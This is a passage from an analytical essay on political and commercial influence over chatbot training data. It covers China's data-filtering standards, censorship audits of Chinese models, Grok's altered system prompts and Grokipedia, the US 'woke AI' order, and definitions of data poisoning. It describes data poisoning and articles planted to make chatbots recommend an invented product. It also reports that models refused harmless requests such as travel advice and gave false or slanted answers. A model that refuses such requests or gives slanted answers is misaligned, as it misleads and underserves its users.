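People who plant falsehoods in public places aren't protecting any work of their own. The companies' conduct may explain their anger, and perhaps excuse a harmless prank, but it doesn't justify misleading strangers. An artist who uses Nightshade can reduce this problem by stating next to the picture that it is altered and that AI developers may not use it. A careful developer will then leave the picture out of its training data, and one that trains on it anyway has knowingly taken a risk with its own users.

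## China's legal rules for training data

In the cases so far, developers chose which values to teach a model, even when outsiders tried to interfere. In China, the government makes part of that choice by law. A company that offers a chatbot to the public there must keep certain political content out of its training data, check samples of the data for that content, and test whether the finished model refuses certain questions.

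### From broad principles to percentages

The basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government bodies issued together and which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services for the public in mainland China, so a company or university can develop a model for its own research without following them. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", a Communist Party list of twelve values that includes democracy, equality and patriotism. It also prohibits many kinds of content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, obscenity and fake information. Article 7 requires companies to use training data from lawful sources and to work to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

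If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS.

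The measures don't specify how much prohibited content is too much. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set numerical limits in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Most of these limits reappear in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. GB/T standards are recommended, but this one is meant to support registration, so companies have good reason to follow it.

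| Stage | What the 2025 standard requires |
|---|---|
| Before collecting from a source | Take a random sample, and don't collect if more than 5% of the content is unlawful or "unhealthy" |
| After collecting | Sample again, and don't train on the source if the share exceeds 5% |
| Before training | Filter all the data, for example with keywords, classifiers and manual checks |
| Check of the filtered data | At least 96% acceptable in a manual sample of 4,000 or more items, and at least 98% in an automated check of a tenth or more of the data |
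| Test of the finished model | Refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones |

Twenty-nine kinds of content count as unlawful or unhealthy. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven violate individual rights such as privacy. A sexist joke, a leaked trade secret and an article that harms China's image therefore all count towards the same 5% limit.

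The permitted questions, which the model has to answer, must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't comply by making its model refuse every question about China. Under the standard, companies should also bring answers closer to scientific common sense and "mainstream perception".

The 2024 document also banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard's section on training data has no such clause, though much blocked political text would presumably fall under the 29 kinds anyway. The 2025 standard adds a requirement to inspect models regularly for backdoors.

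Later additions have been narrower. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration asked for comments on draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), the draft calls for companies to use datasets that conform to core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture. The earlier rules mostly list what to keep out of the data, while the draft also describes what to include. Ethics guidelines for AI applications followed in May 2026. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the 2025 standard, calls them a "soft constraint".

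### One source, sampled twice

Suppose a developer wants to use the archive of a Chinese-language news site in Singapore, which has 200,000 articles. It takes a random sample of 1,000 and judges 43 of them unlawful:

43 / 1,000 = 4.3%

This is below 5%, so the developer may collect the archive. It then samples another 1,000 of the collected articles and finds that 56, or 5.6%, are unlawful, so it is not allowed to train on any of the archive.

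The two samples could differ by chance alone. The standard doesn't set a sample size for this test, and with 1,000 articles the margin of error around the first result is

1.96 × √(0.043 × 0.957 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

so the true share could easily be anywhere from 3.0% to 5.6%. A developer who wanted the archive could take a small sample and hope, while a cautious one might avoid any source near the limit.

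If the second sample had also come out at 4.3%, the developer could have used the archive after filtering it. About 8,600 of the articles would be unlawful. If the archive were the developer's entire text dataset, the filter would have to remove at least 4,694 of them to pass the automated check, which allows 2%:

(8,600 − 4,694) / (200,000 − 4,694) ≈ 2.0%

The automated check may be easier to pass than it looks, because a company can use similar keyword lists and classifiers for both the filter and the check. The check will then often miss the same unlawful articles that the filter missed.

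A source can be a whole web domain, so failing the 5% test also excludes a site's articles about football and the weather. A large portal with the same political column but much more other content might pass and have only the column removed. The rule therefore favours sites that seldom write about politics, or that write about it in the approved way. C4's word list had a similar flaw because a single word could remove a whole document, but the 5% test can remove an entire newspaper.

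Many of the artists who use Nightshade would welcome other parts of the standard. Developers may not collect pages that a site's robots.txt file disallows, must get consent to train on personal information, and must let users opt their conversations out of training within four clicks. The standard's American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, think it is unclear how far anyone can enforce its stricter demands in such a competitive industry.

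Regulators sometimes intervene over data. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reported that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for its crawlers. Pan and Xu (2026) quote the report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed audit of how these models answer.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

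Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. They took the subjects from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

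Some answers were false or misleading, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another, when asked about internet censorship, described the government's management of the internet as lawful and didn't mention the blocking of foreign sites. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American range.

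The researchers chose many of these questions because China censors their subjects, so the refusal rates don't reflect ordinary use. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used a broader set of social issues and found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Its refusals were concentrated on subjects such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. Users can still run into the restrictions by accident. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

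American models, too, sometimes behave as if the speech laws of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere, according to a Fortune (2026) report on tests by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board ran the tests from Australia, giving ten models identical political prompts about ten countries. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models discuss political figures, Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Some apparent refusals only mean that the model doesn't know the person, according to the study.

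### Data, post-training or filters?

A company can restrict political answers by removing text from the training data, by teaching the model to refuse in post-training, or by placing a filter between the model and the user. The filter is the easiest to detect. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 model on 646 sensitive topics through the company's own service, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A model that has learned to refuse normally does so in a sentence, so separate software probably produced the message.

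A filter of this kind can't explain all the refusals, because R1 also refuses when people download it and run it on their own computers. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of this built-in censorship, also tested its 10,030 prompts on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and found only 13 clear refusals, most of them about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. DeepSeek and Alibaba work under the same law, but it regulates public services and not the models behind them. Alibaba may therefore do more of its censoring with filters, though the study didn't test this.

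Post-training is harder to separate from data. Pan and Xu reasoned that if Chinese models had simply absorbed the censored Chinese web, they should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 measures, refused least often, but its academic origins might explain that.

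Pan and Xu think companies are probably restricting their models on purpose to comply with the rules, but they say their study can't prove cause and effect. Their comparison of languages also does not rule out deliberate filtering of data. The 5% limit applies to sources in every language, so a developer who followed it strictly would have removed both English and Chinese accounts of Tiananmen.

The form of the answers gives another clue. A model that has never read about Liu Xiaobo is more likely to guess than to refuse to discuss him. Polite refusals usually come from post-training, and Al Mamun and colleagues showed with questions about lawyers and gamers that few examples are needed to teach them. The legal test also requires refusals, which data filtering alone is unlikely to produce. Missing data can cause errors like the Japanese nuclear scientist, but a weak model might also have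 made him up.

Developers also seem to adjust their models to their customers. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Chinese models made for the domestic market differed from those made for foreign users. If the Chinese web alone shaped these models, the intended market should matter less. Post-training and filters therefore probably cause most of the refusals, while data may contribute more to omissions and the general tone, though no outsider has measured how much each contributes.

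### Perplexity's retraining of R1

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a copy of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects China censors. Perplexity says that experts picked about 300 such subjects and that it trained the model on about 40,000 prompts in several languages, paired with factual answers.

A small amount of extra training changed R1's answers, which suggests that it had already learned much of the relevant history and had then learned to withhold it. The evidence is inconclusive because the training answers also supplied facts, and R1 may have learned them there. A better test would use censored subjects that the 40,000 prompts didn't cover.

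Perplexity presented the work as removing bias, which is a fair description for many questions. Chinese soldiers killed protesters in 1989, and Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize, so a model becomes more accurate when its answers include these facts. Replacing refusals with answers is also an improvement, whatever view the answers express.

But choosing the subjects was also curation. Perplexity looked for topics the Chinese government suppresses, not topics that American companies or their customers prefer to avoid. The name R1 1776 refers to the year of American independence, which suggests the project wasn't neutral. Facts alone can't settle whether Taiwan should be independent, so someone at Perplexity had to decide what a good answer to that kind of question looks like. R1 1776 is best described as correcting the original model's factual answers while countering its curation on questions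 of judgment with Perplexity's own.

Perplexity's changes to R1 would be hard to call poisoning, because DeepSeek had published the model under a licence that lets anyone modify it, and Perplexity renamed its version and explained what it had done. It would be different if someone had slipped the same examples into the developer's data unnoticed, and the same is true of the misaligned documents that OpenAI tested. Chinese officials would object to the examples in either case because of their content.

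### What Chinese officials mean by poisoning

China's security services have warned repeatedly about poisoned data. In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security published an article on polluted training data, which China Daily summarised (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). The ministry cited research in which adding 0.01% of false text raised harmful output by 11.2%. Taken at face value, this would raise a rate of 1% to about 1.1%. The ministry's examples of pollution included false information and invented stories, but also "biased viewpoints".

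In its coverage of the ministry's warning, the state magazine Beijing Review kept closer to the security definition and described data poisoning as a deliberate cyberattack (Lan, 2025, *AI*). State security authorities issued another warning in April 2026, according to Global Times' *China's state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026).

Other writers use "poisoning" to mean political influence. An article on the Chinese portal Sina, *The AI You Use Every Day May Have Been "Poisoned"* (2026), warns that hostile foreign forces could mass-produce political rumours that smear the Party and the government. The tactic is plausible, since the Pravda network does something similar to other countries, but the problem is that the Chinese state also decides what counts as a rumour.

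People who prepare training data may regard the lack of an official position as pollution. For *Spear and Shield in the Battle over Data*, a China Youth Daily report, Zhang and Wang (2026) interviewed a data annotator whose team was training a language model on a subject with few sources. He complained that foreign models gave ambiguous answers about ethnic issues. His team therefore looks for official sources and scores other data on five criteria, including values and factual accuracy. The team treats official text as clean data, while Waight and colleagues treated it as a source of slant in American models.

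### Fines for steering chatbots

Most of the "poisoning" that Chinese regulators punish is commercial. It grew out of generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing web content so that chatbots will cite it. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed how easy this is in its annual consumer rights programme. A GEO company invented a smart wristband and published more than ten articles praising it. Within two hours, several leading chatbots were recommending the product (Chen and Wang, 2026, *Safeguarding the Bottom Line of Data Security*). The chatbots found the articles by searching the web, so the case did not involve training.

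Chinese reporting often uses one word for both corrupting a model's training data and corrupting the sources it looks up. In Beijing Youth Daily's *The Information Contest behind an AI Recommendation* (2026), Lian Yunbo, an engineer at a government research institute, asks people to distinguish the two. He compares the second to giving the model a reference library that someone has tampered with. The newspaper found in June that the business had survived the exposé and that some firms had renamed their services to sound more respectable.

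Local regulators have since fined at least two GEO firms 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) each. The firm in Beijing's Chaoyang district had made up the score of 99.6, 49% market share and 99% renewal rate it claimed on its website. The one in Shenzhen had tested chatbots to learn what they tend to cite, then posted made-up industry ratings on social media. IT Home's *Shenzhen GEO Provider Fined 50,000 Yuan* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen regulator treated this as false advertising under the law on unfair competition. Fines of this size are unlikely to deter a profitable firm. According to Pentzek's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026), China also has voluntary industry standards for GEO that cover manipulation, pricing and contracts.

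Chen and Zhu (2026), legal scholars at Nankai University, argue in *Clarifying the Boundary between GEO "Optimisation" and "Poisoning"* that companies may promote true, checkable information to chatbots, even repeatedly. They would judge content by whether it is true, whether it is spread by proper methods, whether people can recognise it as advertising, and whether it misleads consumers or harms competition. True statements can still fail if someone has selected and repeated them to create a one-sided picture. Regulators wouldn't have to prove that any chatbot repeated a false claim, because publishing the claim is already an offence.

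This test is more useful than those in most security definitions, and it would cover the 11 Israeli-funded websites that look like separate organisations. Chen and Zhu apply it only to business, but if applied to politics it would also cover the Chinese government's scripts in commercial newspapers, which readers can't recognise as the state's work.

### Whose rules, and for whom?

The Chinese government has published a list of prohibited content, a numerical limit and a test that apply to all companies serving the Chinese public, while most developers keep the details of their filtering private. A state also has a better claim than a private company to set such rules for its own territory. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial, and the American government now sets requirements on political slant in the models it buys. The Chinese rules also protect privacy and copyright and forbid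 discrimination. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, judged that the government had revised the 2023 measures substantially after public comments and had become more tolerant of immature services.

This is a reasonable argument for having some rules, but it gives only weak support to China's. False information is only one item on the list, and the ban on harming the national image has no exception for true statements. An accurate account of Liu Xiaobo's imprisonment could count towards the 5% limit, just as an invented scandal could. The Chinese rules therefore differ from Germany's ban on denying a well-documented crime, because they can keep accurate records out of the training data.

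The people affected also have no good way to object. Users may complain to a company or a regulator that a service breaks the rules, but the measures give them no procedure for complaining that the rules have removed something true. Companies don't have to tell a website owner that an archive failed the 5% test, and they don't have to publish their forbidden questions or their keyword lists, which should contain at least 10,000 entries. A public argument for dropping the political prohibitions might itself be prohibited content, which would make it less likely to appear in the next model's training data.

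The effects also reach users outside China. The measures don't stop DeepSeek from giving foreign users a model without these restrictions, but people around the world downloaded the version that refuses. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies may build products on Chinese models and spread the censorship unintentionally. Someone in Brazil who uses such a product may not know that it runs on a Chinese model, and has even less influence over China's rules than a user in China does.

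## Grok and the American dispute over political slant

In the United States, political choices about a model's training data are mostly up to the company that makes it. At xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, Elon Musk largely makes those choices. In June 2025 he announced that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain Grok on the result. He said models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". According to The Decoder, he had already complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media".

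Musk also asked users to submit "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true (Business Today, 2025). Even if every submission were true, the collection would probably be one-sided, because people asked for divisive facts will mostly send the ones that annoy their opponents.

Developers routinely filter and rewrite training text, but an owner rarely says in public that he wants to correct everything at once and that the errors are those of his political opponents.

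### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, is the closest thing to a rewritten corpus that outsiders can read. It opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026).

Grokipedia was at first less of a rewrite than Musk had promised. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that many of its articles closely resembled Wikipedia's and that some contained identical passages. Grokipedia's articles were longer and had more citations, but more of those citations were to questionable sources. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports that later studies found its use of unreliable sources rises further in articles on politics and other controversial subjects. The journalist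 Bill Adair, who read its articles about himself, criticizes its errors in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), but he also found that AI is good at digging up details from obscure corners of the internet.

Koch and Posztos (2026) measured Grokipedia's politics in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* by comparing its biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the writer supports conservatives and the probability that the writer supports liberals. An article's lean is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second. For example, both sites report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion, but Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the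 writer supports conservatives near 1 for Grokipedia's sentence and near 0 for Wikipedia's.

In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. Only 53% of the Democratic ones did, and their average lean hardly changed. For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers then compared the shift with *x*, a score based on each politician's votes. Negative scores are liberal and positive ones conservative. The line that best fits the data from November is

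shift = 0.067 + 0.227*x*

A conservative with a score of 0.5 therefore moves right by about 0.18, while a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum without favouring a party. This is only partly convincing, because an even stretch would leave a politician with a score of zero in place, and Grokipedia moves that politician right by 0.067. The score that doesn't change is about −0.3, among the Democrats. The shift could be a slant in Grokipedia or the correction of a slant in Wikipedia, and there is no way to tell which from the study.

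The researchers found no sign that Grokipedia gives extra help to politicians Musk supports. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political fund had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without his money. The samples are small, but the similar shifts make very strong favouritism unlikely. A bigger problem is that the classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions, so some of the difference between the sites may come from Grokipedia describing those positions more often.

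### Cited, but not known to be trained on

Chatbots cite Grokipedia, but far less often than Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson quote a March 2026 count of about 356,000 Grokipedia citations across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. Like the citations of the Pravda network and the Hanover Institute, these come from retrieval and reveal little about training.

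None of these studies establishes whether xAI has carried out the second half of Musk's plan, which was to retrain Grok on the rewritten text. Other developers might train on it unintentionally, since it is on the public web and some quality filters favour text in the style of Wikipedia. Their models would then learn partly from Grok's judgment of what is true, in a form that looks like a reference work.

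That judgment gets little outside checking. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to accept them, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok has increasingly suggested changes of its own. In the sample that DiResta and Robertson studied, xAI's automated accounts had made 57.8% of all edit requests. The editing system stopped on 24 April 2026 without any announcement. Months later, the article on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, still didn't mention that the company had gone public in June. Grokipedia had started accepting edits again by 1 October, according to IT Home's *Musk's AI Wikipedia Grokipedia Launches Version 0.3* (2026).

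### Changes to Grok's instructions

The best-known cases of tampering with Grok involved its system prompt, not its training data. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. A change to it takes effect at once and doesn't alter the model's parameters, so the company can reverse it just as quickly.

In February 2025 an xAI employee changed the prompt so that Grok would ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The Decoder reports that xAI confirmed the change but called it unauthorised. In May Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and promised to publish Grok's prompts and check changes to them more carefully.

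In both cases xAI judged the change by whether it had been authorized. But the instructions it had approved were political too. According to TechCrunch's *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order*, Grok's prompts have included instructions not to defer to mainstream media, to look for contrarian information even if it is politically incorrect, and to refer to Musk's own views on controversial subjects. Telling a chatbot to ignore Musk's critics is not very different from telling it to consult Musk. xAI treated the first as misconduct and the second as part of the product because it had approved only the second. Such a rule protects an owner from employees' unauthorized changes but doesn't help users who object to the owner's choices.

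### The order on "woke AI"

A month after Musk's announcement, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Conservatives use "woke" to describe left-wing views on race and gender. The order sets two principles for these models. Under "truth-seeking", they must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

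The neutrality principle also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily access them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. Taken alone, the rule against encoding judgments would let a company sell the government a slanted model as long as it disclosed the slant, but the sentence before it in the principle requires models to be neutral.

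The word "intentionally" also limits the ban, which wouldn't cover a slant that a model picked up unintentionally from the web, such as the more favourable answers about China that American models give in Chinese. The government would have to object to those answers on the grounds that they are untruthful.

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, gave detailed guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to ask vendors for a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of bias tests and anything done in pretraining or post-training that affects factual accuracy. They may also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US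 federal government, but the list has no matching item for changes made to please the federal government.

The guidance does not specifically require a list of training sources. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### From principle to contract

Agencies have turned these principles into contract terms in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, went through two drafts in 2026 before settling on a clause.

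| Document | On neutrality | On information from vendors |
|---|---|---|
| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles, with DEI named as a dogma | Notice of changes that may increase bias |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Contractors must "ensure" that models follow the principles, and DEI is no longer named | Notice of such changes within seven days |
| GSA final clause, effective 19 October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually and objectively | Notice within seven days of changes that materially increase bias |
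| Pentagon guidance, 20 October 2026 | Compliance with the order is mandatory | Templates telling vendors what documents to supply |

The June draft dealt with training data most directly. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), it listed ways a contractor might introduce ideological content, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval sources and system prompts. Under that draft, choosing training text for its politics could have breached a contract, even if every document was accurate.

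Companies objected that they often resell models made by others. One industry group said such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments and hardly mentions the "unbiased AI principles". But the clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend their use at any time.

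The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original order. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that Pentagon officials can adapt the contract language to each purchase. The order and the budget office's guidance were still in force in late 2026, but how much neutrality a vendor had to promise depended on which agency was buying.

### Does the order have a slant of its own?

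Critics with different politics object to the order. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that it isn't neutral because it rules out some left-leaning views but no right-leaning ones. He suspects that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke" (quoted in Jewish World Review). The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, says the order would make companies conform to the administration's ideology. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, considers neutrality a worthy goal but thinks it doesn't translate into enforceable policy.

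The text of the order supports Jain. It defines DEI to include "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", and has no similar list of right-wing ideas. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, said "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Some of the listed concepts involve testable claims, such as the claim that unconscious bias affects hiring. A truthful model has to report the evidence on these claims whether or not it supports them, so the order's two principles could conflict.

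The order responds to a reasonable complaint. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and Vikings when people asked for pictures of them. Such pictures are inaccurate whatever the viewer's politics, and a government can sensibly refuse to buy a product that makes these mistakes. The order also applies only to federal purchases, whereas China's rules bind every service offered to the public. That difference may be smaller in practice, because training a separate model for the government is expensive, and a developer that wants federal contracts may prefer to change the model everybody uses.

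Later documents are less openly one-sided. Vought's guidance repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and the final GSA clause is milder still. Much now depends on the tests, and the June draft would have let GSA keep its test questions secret until it took action against a contractor. If officials keep the questions secret in this way, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a test treats left-wing and right-wing answers alike.

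### Left or right of what?

To decide whether a model is neutral, an official needs a way to measure its politics. Researchers have mostly used political questionnaires, which have tended to place leading chatbots left of centre. Newer tests use material from real politics. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) has models vote on past parliamentary motions and compares the results with the parties' votes. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses politicians' social media posts.

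Comparing a model with real parties gives a result that is easier to interpret than a questionnaire score, but the political centre differs between countries, so a model that votes with the middle of one parliament may be on the left of another. Models may also adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking, so the results can depend partly on how the tester comes across.

Grok's politics, as seen in Grokipedia, could accurately be called left-leaning or right-leaning, depending on whether they are measured in absolute terms or against Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which both encyclopedias mostly framed subjects in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

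No collection of text is free of slant. The raw web is heavily American, and Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately Western, young, white and male, as are the people who wrote many of the sources they cite. Yet Musk's plan and the federal order both seem to assume that a model would be neutral if developers stopped adding their own politics, or removed the politics already in the data.

A developer could try to correct the balance, but would first have to choose a target. Suppose a dataset has 100 articles about a proposed tax, and 70 of them support it because its supporters write more. A poll finds that 45% of the public supports it. To match the poll, the developer would have to count each opposing article more heavily than each supporting one, by a factor of

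(55 / 30) / (45 / 70) ≈ 2.9

The factor would be 70 / 30, or about 2.3, to give both sides equal space. Leaving the articles alone gives more influence to the people who write more. The developer could also favour economists, who might disagree with the public. Each of these datasets is neutral by one standard and slanted by the others, and more data wouldn't settle which standard is right.

Some slants are still worse than others, and some corrections have a sound basis. Anyone can check whether a law passed or a quotation is real without first finding the political centre. Developers can also test whether a model treats opposing requests alike without needing a neutral dataset. Vought's guidance mentions tests with pairs of political prompts, and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) trains models to treat political sides more consistently.

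Someone still has to decide which requests make a fair pair. If a model writes a good speech for raising a tax and a weak one for cutting it, it is probably slanted. But if one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another asks for evidence that they don't, a model that answered both with equal confidence would pass the test while misleading the first user.

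## Do intention, permission or content draw the line?

No training set is politically neutral, so poisoning can't simply mean pushing a model away from neutral. Whether text counts as poison may instead depend on what the person who supplied it intended, whether they had permission, or what the model learned.

Philosophers of education argued over a similar problem in the 1960s. Teachers and indoctrinators both give beliefs to people who can't yet judge them, often in the same way, but hardly anyone thinks they are doing the same thing. John Wilson revived the subject in 1964 with his essay "Education and Indoctrination", and *The Concept of Indoctrination* (Lang, 1971) covers the first six years of the debate that followed. Philosophers tried to define indoctrination by intention, method or content, but critics found counterexamples to each. Others defined it by its outcome, the pupil's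 state of mind.

"Indoctrination" was once an ordinary word for teaching. According to Lang's *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (2007), it became a term of blame in the early twentieth century, when John Dewey and other Progressive educators campaigned against authoritarian schools. "Poisoning" has never been a neutral word, and people who apply it to someone else's text have usually already decided that something is wrong.

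### Meant to harm or deceive

Under the intention test, people poison a model when they choose or plant text to harm or deceive someone. Security researchers often build intention into their definitions. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes poisoning as an adversary "intentionally manipulating" training data. The definition in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), a paper on image models, covers injecting, deleting or altering data "with the intent to corrupt".

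The intention test has considerable advantages. Under it, novelists who write about murderous robots don't count as poisoners, and neither do the makers of C4, whose word list removed so much African American English. It also helps a developer predict what the person responsible will do next. Someone who skewed a dataset by mistake will probably help to repair it, while someone who did it on purpose will look for another way to tamper with the data.

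R. M. Hare argued in "Adolescents into Adults" (1964) that intention draws the line. He wrote that he and a German who had written a rhyme might teach a child the same thing in the same way, but the German wanted the child to go on taking its morality from its elders, while Hare wanted it to learn to think for itself. J. P. White (1967) defined indoctrinating as trying to make someone believe something so firmly that nothing will shake the belief. Ivan Snook (1970) defined it as teaching with the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence.

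Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, tested this view against classroom cases. In one, a teacher presents three views of stealing and wants the pupils to make up their own minds, but the teacher's preference shows and some pupils adopt it out of awe. In another, a teacher plays devil's advocate for killing murderers and convinces some pupils. In a third, a lesson on slavery unintentionally leaves the class believing that white southerners are bigots. None of these teachers intended to indoctrinate, yet their pupils hold the beliefs as uncritically as if they had been indoctrinated deliberately. Casement concluded that the final test is what happens to the learner. People influence models unintentionally too, as American health agencies presumably did with their vaccination schedules.

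White had already pointed out the problem with a view like Casement's. If a teacher indoctrinates whenever a pupil picks up a false belief from something the teacher did, "indoctrination" covers nearly everything. "Poisoning" would become just as broad if it covered anything that misleads a model, since any web page can do that. Casement's answer was to recognise both intentional and unintentional indoctrination. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) similarly treats "imperfect data curation" as a threat alongside deliberate contamination. Including both makes sense for anyone who has to repair a model, but it doesn't help to decide whom to blame.

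The Chinese newspaper scripts don't fit either kind neatly. Their writers meant to mislead newspaper readers. The intention test could cover the scripts even if no official was thinking about chatbots, just as a person who leaves a poisoned cake for a neighbour is still a poisoner if the postman eats it. The test wouldn't cover the many companies and universities that repeat official phrases on their websites. White called teachers in a similar position "unwitting tools" of whoever had arranged the curriculum. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) spreads the responsibility over a system of people in authority, who all contribute to making others closed-minded. That describes the Chinese web better, though there may be nobody in that system who intended the final result.

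Good intentions are a harder problem for the test. Silverbook wanted kinder AI, and the people who wrote Israel's websites may believe what they say. A test based only on malice would allow all of them to flood the web. It might also clear some of the Pravda network's staff, since people who spread propaganda often agree with it. A test based on intent to deceive works better. It would rule out a firm making one client look like 11 independent organisations, however good the cause, but would allow an openly machine-written novel.

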